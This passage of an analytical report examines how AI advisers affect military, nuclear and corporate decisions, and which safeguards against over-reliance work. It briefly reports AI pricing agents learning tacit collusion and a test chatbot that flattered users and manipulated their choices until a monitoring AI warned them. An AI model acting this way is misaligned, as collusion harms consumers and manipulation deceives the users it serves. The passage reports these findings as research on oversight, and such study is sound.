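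Reviewing more targets can also use up the time AI saves. A team with eight hours a day for review can spend four hours on each of two proposed strikes. If AI proposes 40 strikes, the team has 12 minutes for each. The thousands of strikes on Iran suggest that US forces used at least part of the saved time to hit more targets. But the account doesn't include how long commanders spent on each target or how many they rejected, so we can't conclude from it that they took less care. Most of the 2,000 people in the older cell may have been collecting and sorting information, and replacing that work wouldn't necessarily mean that people exercised less judgement.

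Militaries seem to want mostly speed from AI. Kahn and colleagues note that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI in their command structures to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it. An organisation that measures success by how short that time is will tend to treat an hour a commander spends thinking as a delay.

The evidence from Maven is about choosing targets in a war that has already begun. The deadline for deciding whether to start a war may be much less fixed. Unlike a Patriot crew facing an incoming missile, a president considering an attack can often wait, and waiting may be worth more to her than any advice. If her staff can produce a war plan in an hour instead of a month, she could spend the rest of the month looking for reasons not to use it. She could also order the attack that afternoon, before her diplomats have had a reply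 from the other side. If a rival can also move faster, she may find it much harder to wait.

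## What changes when rivals consult AI too?

A leader may know she ought to check an AI system's advice and still act on it at once because she fears her rival will move first. A small game shows how. In a crisis, two governments each get a recommendation from an AI system, and each can either check it or rush (act on it immediately). The payoffs below are illustrative, and the leader's comes first in each pair.

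| | Rival checks | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader checks | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Leader rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival checks, the leader gets 4 by rushing and 3 by checking. If the rival rushes, she gets 1 by rushing and 0 by checking. Rushing is better for each side whatever the other does, so both rush and get 1 when they could have had 3 by both checking. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither government trusts AI too much and both know the advice may be wrong.

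Now suppose that rushing against a rival who checks brings only 2. Checking is then the best response to a rival who checks, so mutual checking is stable. Mutual rushing is stable too, because a government that checks alone still gets 0. The leader's best choice now depends on how likely she thinks it is that her rival will check. If T is the payoff from rushing against a checker, she should check when that probability is above

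**1 ÷ (4 − T)**

This is one half when T is 2 and two-thirds when T is 2.5. Once T reaches 3, she has no reason to check even if she is completely confident in the rival.

### When a state can afford to check

A nuclear-armed state has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. The side that rushes then gains less, because it faces retaliation, and the side that checks loses less, because it can still respond. If T is 2 and a checker caught by a rusher gets 0.5 instead of 0, the leader should check if she thinks there is more than a one-third chance that her rival will too. If a checker caught by a rusher gets more than 1, she should check whatever her rival does.

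Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, makes a similar argument without the game. He thinks the more confident states are in their second-strike capabilities, the less likely they are to adopt AI in dangerous ways, such as letting algorithms run early warning without people or putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines. Fear of a fast defeat could also lead states to plan to launch before incoming missiles land, or to give local commanders advance authority to launch. The prospect of losing its weapons within minutes gives a state some reason to accept these risks, which it would not have if its submarines could retaliate days later.

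In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Oko did not use machine learning, but Horowitz worries that a government with too much faith in an AI warning system would remove the watch officers, or that the officers would stop doubting the system. There have been hardly any real attacks, so developers would have to train such a system on simulated ones, and its accuracy in a real crisis would be uncertain.

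Horowitz notes that senior US officials seem unenthusiastic about using AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would also find automation more tempting. Russia fits the argument only loosely, because he attributes its interest to its weak conventional forces rather than to doubts that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. He says it is too early for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

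The strongest objection is that AI could destroy the confidence the argument depends on. Horowitz describes how drones could continuously watch mobile missile launchers, and how seabed sensors between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could detect passing submarines. He replies that finding a launcher is much easier than destroying it, since it may have moved by the time a missile arrives. The attacker would also have to find nearly all the launchers at once. Tracking submarines would take a huge number of sensors and better batteries and underwater communication. But he accepts that the danger grows if these technologies advance faster than experts expect.

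His reply is more convincing for large arsenals than for small ones. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is about 1 in 38,000 for a state with 100 launchers, but 35 per cent for a state with 10. AI surveillance would therefore threaten small nuclear powers first, and Horowitz expects insecure states like these to be the most tempted by risky uses of AI. He adds that they may be the least willing to sign an agreement to keep people in control of launches. His argument is a good reason to expect restraint from the United States, but it gives little reassurance about a crisis in which one side fears losing its arsenal.

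Secure weapons may not be enough in a dictatorship either. Horowitz points out that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, so they might automate nuclear launches to make sure nobody disobeys an order.

### When rivals use the same model

Two governments or companies can easily end up consulting the same LLM. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) paired people with people, and each of 16 LLMs with a copy of itself, to test how well they could match or avoid their partner's answers without communicating. The prompts were open-ended, such as to name a city or a letter of the alphabet. When the researchers rewarded matching answers, two people gave the same answer 31 per cent of the time and two copies of an LLM did so 72 per cent of the time. When they rewarded different answers, people still matched 3.5 per cent of the time and copies of an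 LLM 27 per cent.

The LLMs often wrote in their reasoning that they should choose something obscure, but their choices still coincided far more often than people's. Raising the LLMs' randomness setting made their choices coincide less often, but still more often than people's. Different LLMs also matched each other more often than people did, though less often than copies of the same LLM.

This similarity could help rivals who want to coordinate. Two navies that hope to avoid a clash might settle on an unspoken boundary more easily if their AI advisers suggest the same line on the map. But naming a city is much simpler than finding a limit both sides would accept, so the experiment is only weak evidence that LLMs would help.

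Companies usually want to differ from their competitors. Suppose one market is worth $10 million to a company alone in it, but only $4 million each to two companies that share it. A smaller market is worth $6 million to a lone entrant. If both companies follow an LLM's advice to enter the larger market, they make $8 million in total instead of the $16 million they would have made by splitting up, and either would have made more in the smaller one. The trendslop findings, in which seven models tended to favour the same options, make this a realistic worry. An adviser that all competitors can consult also gives none of them a lasting advantage, unless one has better data to give it or uses the answers better.

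When AI advice leads rivals to the same choice, the crowding sometimes corrects itself. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which prices, capacity and ratings responded to the LLMs' choices. Those choices were extremely similar on the first day, but whether they stayed similar depended on the market's rules, not on which models took part. A company that has just built a factory in a crowded market, however, can't adjust the next day.

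Switching AI suppliers may not change the advice a company gets very much. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both missed. Neither company had publicly disclosed a connection between the models. Both models are now old, but a buyer today would have just as much trouble finding out about such a link.

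An opponent who can predict the advice a leader receives can exploit it. Suppose a navy can guard only one of two ports. If it chooses by tossing a coin, an attacker finds the unguarded port half the time. If it follows an LLM's recommendation, and the attacker can predict that recommendation 80 per cent of the time by asking the same LLM, the attacker succeeds 80 per cent of the time. But the attacker would need to guess what the navy had told the LLM, and the answers might vary from run to run, as they did in the tests by Jensen and colleagues. Nobody seems to have measured how well an outsider can predict advice based on secret files. If the navy wants to be unpredictable, it should toss a coin rather than ask an LLM to choose at random, because LLMs do this poorly.

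Rivals who rely on the same AI model are likely to make the same mistakes. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites a 2021 result by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, these shared mistakes can make the overall outcome worse, even if the algorithm is better than anything they used before. Using different models only partly avoids this, because their errors overlap too.

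If two rival governments use the same AI model in a crisis, the mistakes they share can make war either more or less likely than separate mistakes would. Suppose each government's AI system falsely reports an imminent attack in 10 per cent of crises. If the errors are independent, at least one government gets a false alarm in 19 per cent of crises, and both do in 1 per cent. If the governments share a model and their systems always fail together, both figures are 10 per cent. Sharing a model therefore nearly halves the risk of war if one false alarm is enough to start it. But if a calm government can usually reassure a frightened one, so that war requires both to be mistaken, sharing a model makes war ten times as likely.

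### When every company delegates its strategy

Companies advised by AI may also compete less. *AI and collusion frontiers opportunities and challenges* (2026), a blog post from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, warns that AI systems told to maximise profits may learn to coordinate even if nobody intends them to. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) found signs of this in a simulation where LLMs decided how much each company would produce and invest. The larger companies did the most to push the market towards collusion. When some companies committed to the most profitable response to their rivals' current choices, the market moved back towards normal competition.

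Even very simple algorithms can learn behaviour that looks like collusion. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) had such algorithms play a repeated prisoner's dilemma without seeing the other player's moves, and they often did so. The first version of the checking game is also a prisoner's dilemma, so governments' AI systems could in principle learn mutual restraint the same way. But the algorithms learned by playing many times, and nuclear crises are too rare for that.

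*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, by Nataliia Neshenko and Michael Ryall in the *Strategy Science* special issue, presents a mathematical model of an industry in which every company hands its whole strategy to an AI system. Each system has a catalogue of possible business models, which may contain trillions, and a set of theories about the results each would produce. In every period, the system picks a business model, the company carries it out, and the system updates its theories from the result. It never learns what results the other business models would have produced.

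Neshenko and Ryall prove that the industry eventually reaches a self-confirming equilibrium. Each AI system predicts its company's results almost perfectly and makes the best choice given its predictions, but its predictions about untried business models can stay wrong forever. For example, a company might earn $100 million a year from its current business model, as its AI system predicts. The system also predicts that an untried alternative would earn $80 million, when it would really earn $150 million. The system never recommends the alternative, so it never gets the results that would correct this prediction, and its record of accurate forecasts keeps improving.

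This outcome can be very profitable. *Strategy Science March 2026 Special Issue* (2026), an announcement by the journal's editor, describes the result as "tacitly collusive equilibria". But the paper also allows that each company may have found a distinctive position and have no reason to copy the others. High profits in such an industry would therefore not prove collusion.

A manager could restart the search by adding a new business model to the catalogue. Suppose trying it costs $20 million and has a one-in-four chance of raising annual profit to $150 million, and the company can return to its old model if it fails. For a company that earns $50 million a year, the expected gain over the first year is $25 million, which is more than the cost. For one that earns $100 million, the expected gain is only $12.5 million, so a manager who looks one year ahead won't try it. *Can AI Do Strategy?*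 warns that the result could be "stability without progress".

The weakest part of the paper is its assumption that people can sense what is missing from the catalogue and AI cannot. Neshenko and Ryall say that colleagues object to this assumption more than any other. They support it partly with a 2023 finding that AI was far behind people on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that test reasoning about new problems. That evidence is out of date, because the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that the model scored 97.5 per cent on the original puzzles. However, solving puzzles is very different from noticing that a company needs a new kind of business.

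Neshenko and Ryall point out that human managers can fall into the same trap without AI if they learn only from what they have tried, and governments can too. If an AI adviser recommends threats every year and predicts each time that they will prevent an attack, a year without an attack seems to confirm its advice. The government never learns whether an offer to negotiate would have worked just as well.

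### Could shared advisers help rivals to agree?

Similar advice might also prevent conflicts that neither side wants. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines that every government listens to AI advisers it has good reason to trust, and that all sides accept how the advisers reason. His main concern is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever more capable successors and progress gets out of control. Governments might race towards it, or sabotage each other's AI systems, because they fear a rival will get there first. He thinks they could agree to hold back if they all received the same sound analysis of where these moves lead. He does not want developers to build the advisers to argue for restraint, because nobody would trust advisers built that way.

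The agreement would depend on common knowledge, which means everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the checking game with T at 2, both governments would prefer to check, but each may rush because it wrongly believes its rival has more to gain from rushing. An adviser could tell both governments the true payoffs. If each also knew that the other had heard and believed the same analysis, both could check with much more confidence.

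With T at 4, the same honest adviser would tell each government that it would do better by rushing. Goldhaber's claim that shared advice "turns an adversarial game into a cooperation game" is therefore too strong. The claim holds if the governments had misjudged each other, but not if their interests are opposed. He also expects advisers to suggest technology and institutions for verifying agreements, which could help when interests are opposed by reducing what a government gains from cheating. But this would change the game itself, and both governments would have to accept inspections.

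Misjudgement can also prevent a settlement. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. One believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so it expects 60 from a war and won't accept less. The other believes its own chance is 60 per cent, so it wants at least 50. No deal is possible because their demands add up to 110, which is more than the territory is worth. If an adviser convinced both that the first country's chance was 55 per cent, the first would accept as little as 45 and the second as little as 35. Any division that gave the first country between 45 and 65 would then be better for both than war.

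The two countries would still disagree about where in that range to settle. The adviser would also have trouble making the estimate, because it depends on military secrets and each country would have reason to exaggerate its strength. Shared advice is most likely to help when the important facts are public and the two sides have interpreted them differently.

Each side must also be able to verify that the adviser is neutral. A government is unlikely to accept an estimate from a system that its enemy built or could have altered. Goldhaber worries that AI companies will bias advice about the dangers of AI, that developers will falsely advertise their systems as truthful, and that sycophantic advisers will give each user a different picture. Forethought suggests a "verifiably neutral" website that would analyse politically sensitive disputes, but it doesn't explain how two hostile governments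 could both verify it. Even a neutral adviser can be wrong, and rivals who all trusted it would share its mistakes.

### Who can afford the best advice?

Shared advice also requires roughly equal access. Forethought argues that manipulating the public or profiting from secrets becomes much harder if many people have similar analyses, so it thinks AI tools for forecasting and analysis are most likely to do good if they are widely available. But the best results may take a lot of computing power, so the main users will probably be governments, companies and other large organisations. If more computing power keeps producing better advice, the richest users could outmanoeuvre everyone else.

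A poorer company could lose out in a takeover auction. Suppose a target is equally likely to be worth $100 million or $200 million. A rich bidder has paid for an analysis that reveals the true value, while a poorer one knows only the average, $150 million. If the poorer company bids $150 million, the rich one outbids it when the target is worth $200 million and drops out when it is worth $100 million, so the poorer company wins only when it overpays by $50 million. If it avoids this by never bidding more than $100 million, the rich company can buy a $200 million target for about half its value.

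The size of this advantage depends on how far extra computing can improve the advice. Repeating the same question soon stops helping, but longer analysis or a search through more private data might keep helping.

Unequal access could also make a crisis more dangerous. A government that believes its rival has much better advice may expect to suffer more if the rival moves while it is still checking. In the checking game with T at 2, suppose that being caught this way gives the government a payoff of −1 instead of 0. Checking is then worthwhile only if the rival is at least two-thirds likely to check too, up from one half.

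## Which safeguards work?

A government that checks an AI system's advice still needs a method that catches mistakes. Some safeguards change how a person judges the advice, while others change the advice itself, the organisation that passes it upwards, or the law. Most experiments have tested safeguards for individual users, although organisations make most strategic decisions.

### Making people think first

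Some software uses cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before they can accept the machine's answer. Checklists in medicine and aviation do a similar job. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Those in the forcing groups had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

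| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people follow wrong advice less often, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. It also brought no overall gain over explanations alone, probably because forcing makes people reject good advice as well, as Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people's accuracy fell from about 72 per cent to about 67 per cent.

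Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. On these rough figures, forcing gains 19 points when the AI is wrong and loses 5 when it is right. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, forcing is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. If following bad advice is nine times as harmful as missing good advice, forcing is worthwhile when the AI is wrong more than about 3 per cent of the time. A leader considering a military strike therefore has much more reason to put up with forcing than an official sorting routine applications.

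Later tests have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, and another had to consider what would happen if a step changed. The assumptions group accepted fewer flawed drafts than the other group. But neither group differed significantly from people who answered no such questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the assumptions question reduced over-reliance, although the paper says it "most effectively reduced overreliance".

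The simplest form of forcing is to record one's own view before seeing the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who gave their own diagnosis first scored 82 per cent after seeing the AI's opinion, and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first did about 9 points better. The AI scored at least 87 per cent by itself, so physicians had little to gain from forming their own view first.

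In the same trial, physicians who answered first then pasted their answers into the AI, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In the transcripts, its analysis still appeared to lean towards what the physician had written. A minister who records her own view should therefore keep it out of the prompt.

Recording a view before seeing the AI's advice is still sensible in strategy, but mostly for reasons the trial did not test. It takes a few minutes, preserves disagreements among ministers that might vanish once they have all read the same AI summary, and lets them see afterwards how far the advice moved them. The small loss of accuracy in the trial is weak evidence against doing this in strategy, because GPT-4 was better than unaided physicians at these cases, and nobody knows whether LLMs are better than ministers at strategic decisions.

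### "Look here" instead of "do this"

An AI system can also draw attention to a problem without recommending an answer. *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles. At critical moments in some games, the software showed players the best move (an action signal). In other games it only flagged the moment as critical (an attention signal). Players had no help in the remaining games.

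Action signals and attention signals both improved play. Action signals helped more on the move for which they were given, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Attention signals made players think harder, and their next moves were better too. For expert players, attention signals provided over 70 per cent of the benefit of action signals. Weaker players benefited less from them and often needed explicit advice.

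*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, by Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, explains one reason the best move can backfire. The move may be best only for someone who can follow it up perfectly. Suppose an ingenious diplomatic offer is worth 100 if officials handle the next six weeks without a slip, and 20 if they don't. A plain offer is worth 70 either way. A government with an even chance of avoiding a slip should expect 60 from the ingenious offer, so it would do better with the plain one.

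Attention signals may also do less damage than recommendations when the AI is biased. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. A biased system's recommendations made them choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same system gave descriptive flags instead, their decisions remained unbiased.

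These results probably overstate how much attention signals would help strategists. Chess software can identify critical moments because it plays far better than any person. No AI system has a comparable record at spotting the critical moment in a trade dispute, and officials would soon learn to ignore one that flagged everything. Poulidis and colleagues also advise using action signals when speed matters more than reflection.

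A different kind of alert warns people about the adviser. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that flattered them and tried to steer their choices. For some of them, a second AI system monitored the conversation and warned them when it detected manipulation. People followed 53.7 per cent of the steered recommendations with these warnings and 71.7 per cent without them. When people also had to write a reply to each warning, the warnings had no detectable benefit. Briefing people before the conversation did not significantly help.

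The timely warnings in *AI Watchdog* worked, unlike the general warning label in the experiments on quarrels. But each group in *AI Watchdog* had only 30 people, who had nothing to lose by following bad advice. A monitor would also have to read everything a cabinet told its chatbot, and a compromised monitor could steer ministers itself.

### Changing the advice

An adviser who says how sure it is can be much more useful than one who doesn't. In the earlier decision model, acting gains 1 in good conditions and loses 9 in bad ones, and an adviser who was right 85 per cent of the time was worth nothing. Suppose the adviser is right 95 per cent of the time on half of its cases and 75 per cent on the other half, and says which half each case belongs to. The leader can then act only on the confident recommendations, which raises her expected value from 0 to about 0.20, even though the adviser's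 overall accuracy is still 85 per cent.

Showing the AI's confidence works only if the stated confidence is accurate, and the calibration of current LLMs is inconsistent. People also may not use this information well. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw a confidence figure with the AI's suggestion whenever the AI was uncertain, and they did no better than those who saw only an explanation.

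Explanations can also fail because people may take them as a sign of competence without examining them. *Who Does What*, a study of the roles that people give LLMs, cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate how accurate an LLM's answers were. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the participants who got only 8 per cent of questions right when the AI was wrong saw an explanation every time. No group saw suggestions without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations made things worse, but they clearly gave little protection.

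Vasconcelos and colleagues explain over-reliance by how people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. An explanation therefore helps if it makes checking the answer easier than solving the problem, as a highlighted route through a maze does. An LLM's account of why a foreign president will back down usually doesn't help in this way, because a minister would still have to investigate the president. An explanation that cites page 14 of a particular cable is more useful, because a junior official can look it up.

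*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that cognitive forcing still focuses people's attention on the machine's decision. It proposes that the AI help people test the hypotheses they are considering. A minister who thought an ultimatum was a bluff would get the evidence for and against that view, instead of a recommendation and a defence of it.

Leaders can also ask an LLM to argue against their plan. This takes little effort and may turn up a drawback or an option that everyone has missed. But a model told to object will object to good plans as well as bad ones, so the fact that it objects is not evidence against the plan. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, adds that the dissent may depend on the same model and sources as the original advice. He thinks a real challenge may need operational evidence, the people the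 decision affects, or an independently developed interpretation.

A leader can open a new session, give the model the facts without the plan, and ask what it would do. If it recommends something else, that is some evidence against the plan, and is more informative than an objection the model was told to make. It is unknown whether either method improves strategic decisions.

### As advice moves up through an organisation

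Most leaders see a paper based on a summary of the AI's answer, not the original answer, and the caveats may be gone by then. In Hill's example, an analysis finds with moderate confidence that option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a supplier remains available. The version that reaches the executive says "analysis identifies Option A as optimal".

Hill calls the loss of caveats through successive summaries "qualification attrition". Each summary may be competent, yet the executive approves something that the analysis does not support. Suppose a caveat has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each of four steps: an LLM's summary, a department's paper, the cabinet secretariat's brief and a private secretary's note. It has a 41 per cent chance of reaching the minister. AI can worsen this existing problem by adding steps and making each version look more complete.

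Hill says nobody has tested his theory. He predicts that challenging AI advice with independent evidence will preserve more caveats than generating more AI outputs from the same premises. He also predicts that adding a human signature will do little if the signer cannot see the assumptions or stop the action. An experiment could give executives the same analysis with and without its caveats and compare what they approve.

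If he is right, organisations should record which claims came from an AI system, what it had read, and which caveats each draft dropped. The record would help ministers tell whether two sources are independent, which matters because different LLMs often make the same mistakes. Keeping it takes staff time, and an official in a hurry may label everything "AI-assisted", which would not help the minister. The record should therefore cover only the claims that could change the decision.

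Naming a responsible person gives that person a reason to look for those claims, but it can also be unfair. Hill cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the visible human operator takes the blame for a system that somebody else controlled. An official who must answer for an AI-assisted recommendation needs the time and authority to reject it.

Training has somewhat better support. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than comparable members of the public, though training may not be the reason. Training can also teach people to defer, as the Patriot crews' rote drills did. Kahn and colleagues recommend combining training with changes in design and procedure. The warning label achieved little, so exposing officials to realistic AI errors in training seems more promising than telling them that AI makes mistakes.

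Mandatory delays and second approvals needn't slow routine work if they are limited to steps that are hard to reverse. The second approver needs independent evidence, because someone who reads the same AI summary as the first approver will probably miss the same errors. A delay helps only if someone uses it to check a fact or look for another option, and in a crisis the opponent can use the time too.

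### Law and international commitments

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

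These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to most stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will do little to safeguard the decisions in this report. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and its list of high-risk uses does not include advising a board on a takeover. Article 14 also depends heavily on people being aware of the risk of over-reliance, and the experiments suggest that awareness is a weak defence. Its requirement that two people confirm a biometric match is more demanding, and a government could voluntarily adopt a similar rule for irreversible orders.

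Military commitments are broader but not binding. More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration calls for training that helps personnel understand the limits of AI systems and reduces the risk of automation bias. The first version also called for human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions, but the November 2023 revision left this out.

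In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement didn't say how either country would verify this, or whether AI could analyse the warnings and draft the options a president would rely on. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Those talks could cover what human control requires, but neither country has promised to discuss it.

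### Does a human in the loop only ratify the machine's output?

All these commitments assume that a person who reviews an AI system's output will stop some of its mistakes. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Lauren Kahn (2025) argues that merely placing a person in front of the machine creates "a false sense of security".

An experiment with 27 radiologists supports her. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed them mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced.

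The experienced radiologists did more than approve the advice, since they still got nearly half of those cases right. A reviewer who approves everything has no effect on the outcome, but one who blocks some recommendations can help or hurt, depending on how large the possible loss is relative to the gain. For example, a reviewer might check the earlier adviser who is right 85 per cent of the time, and block half of its bad recommendations to act and a fifth of its good ones. When the possible loss is nine times the gain, following every recommendation loses 0.03 per decision, and adding the reviewer turns this into a gain of about 0.14. When the loss and gain are equal, the same reviewer lowers the gain from 0.45 to about 0.38.

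Human intervention can also be harmful when the machine is clearly better. Kahn describes how US Navy pilots keep their hands off the controls while a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. But the Navy has seen the results of many launches, and the pilot's goal is always clear. A government answering an ultimatum has no such record, and its ministers may disagree about what they want.

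The criticism of human review is therefore right about reviewers who have only the AI's summary and a few minutes, but much weaker for those who have their own evidence, time to use it and permission to refuse. An organisation can find out which kind of reviewers it has by planting a serious error in an exercise and seeing whether anyone stops it.

### A cabinet with 48 hours

Suppose a neighbouring state threatens to take a disputed island by force unless a government withdraws its coastguard from it within 48 hours. As in the earlier decision model, the cabinet thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the neighbour is bluffing, and the loss from refusing a real threat would be nine times the gain from calling a bluff.

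An LLM reads the intelligence files and concludes that the neighbour is bluffing, and the embassy then reports the same view. If each is right 85 per cent of the time, the LLM's conclusion alone falls just short of justifying a refusal. The embassy's agreement is enough to justify one if the embassy relied on its own contacts, but it adds nothing if an attaché put the same files into the same LLM. A one-line record of AI use would show which had happened.

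| Hours | What the cabinet and its staff do |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Each minister writes down a preferred reply, the chance of a bluff and a fact that would change her mind. Nobody shows these notes to an AI system. |
| 2–14 | Diplomats ask for more time. One team analyses the files with an LLM, and a smaller team works without one. |
| 14–26 | Staff trace the claims that could change the decision back to their original sources. |
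| 26–30 | An official with separate evidence argues against the leading option. |
| 30–34 | Ministers compare the analysis with their first notes and make a provisional decision. |
| 34–42 | Ministers rest while staff look for new information. A second person, who has seen the original evidence, must approve any irreversible step. |
| 42–48 | The government sends its reply, with some hours in reserve. |

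The team with the LLM should first ask the LLM which facts and assumptions deserve the ministers' attention. It should ask for a recommendation only later, in a new session that contains no hint of what the cabinet prefers. Forty-eight hours is enough time for ministers to examine the points the LLM flags, whereas a pilot has only seconds before a collision.

Staff cannot check everything the LLM writes, but they can check the claims that could change the decision. If an analysis contains 40 factual claims and each takes half an hour to trace, one official would need 20 hours to check them all. If only six could change the decision, checking those would take three hours. One of the six might be that a neighbouring country's landing ships are in dry dock, which a satellite photograph or a call to an ally could confirm.

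The diplomats may achieve more than either team of analysts. An offer to withdraw the coastguard for a week while talks begin would be easier to reverse than a refusal or a permanent withdrawal. The neighbour's answer would also be evidence of whether it was bluffing. An LLM asked only whether to refuse might never mention this offer, so the ministers' first notes should include any replies not on the list.

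Nobody has tested this proposed timetable as a whole. The team without an LLM will get through less material, and the eight-hour delay could give the neighbour time to prepare. If the neighbour's troops began boarding ships at hour 20, the cabinet might have to give up the delay and the formal debate. The cabinet should still trace the six claims and get the second approval, since several officials working at once could finish both within an hour or two.

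## How can strategic advice be tested before its results are known?

The cabinet with 48 hours has to decide how far to rely on an LLM before anyone knows whether the neighbour is bluffing. Even afterwards, it will learn little about the LLM from the result, because luck plays a part. Suppose a good adviser's plans succeed 70 per cent of the time and a poor adviser's 50 per cent, and the cabinet thinks its adviser is equally likely to be good or poor. One success raises the chance that the adviser is good from 50 per cent to only 58 per cent. The next comparable crisis may be years away, and the cabinet will never see what would have happened if it had chosen the reply it rejected.

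Evaluators therefore look for evidence they can get sooner. They can test the advice itself or test how people use it, and good results on one don't guarantee good results on the other. Officials can reject an excellent model's best recommendations, or do well with a mediocre model by catching its mistakes.

### Scoring forecasts

A strategy depends on predictions, and some of them come true or fail within weeks. An adviser who recommends sanctions might give a 90 per cent chance that two allies will join within a month, a 70 per cent chance that the target's currency will fall by a tenth, and a 20 per cent chance that the target will cut off gas exports. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the allies join but the currency holds and the gas keeps flowing, the adviser's score is

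**(0.1² + 0.7² + 0.2²) ÷ 3 = 0.18**

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

The score rewards forecasters for being honest about their uncertainty. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a forecaster who says so can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 90 per cent can expect 0.25. But an evaluator would need about 130 independent forecasts like this one to have an 80 per cent chance of telling the two forecasters apart. A single plan might yield ten forecasts, and they would not be independent.

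The main flaw, as in forecasting tournaments, is that only questions with quick, clear answers get a score. The sanctions could fail to change the target's policy even if all three forecasts about them were accurate. If the government decides against sanctions, nobody can score the forecasts.

### Replaying past decisions

Evaluators can test a model immediately on a past decision by giving it only what people knew at the time and comparing its advice with what happened. The main flaw is that the model may already know the outcome. Csaszar and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to distinguish prediction from recall. A model trained after March 2026 has probably read about the Krafton ruling, so if it advised the company to pay the earnout, that would be weak evidence of good judgement.

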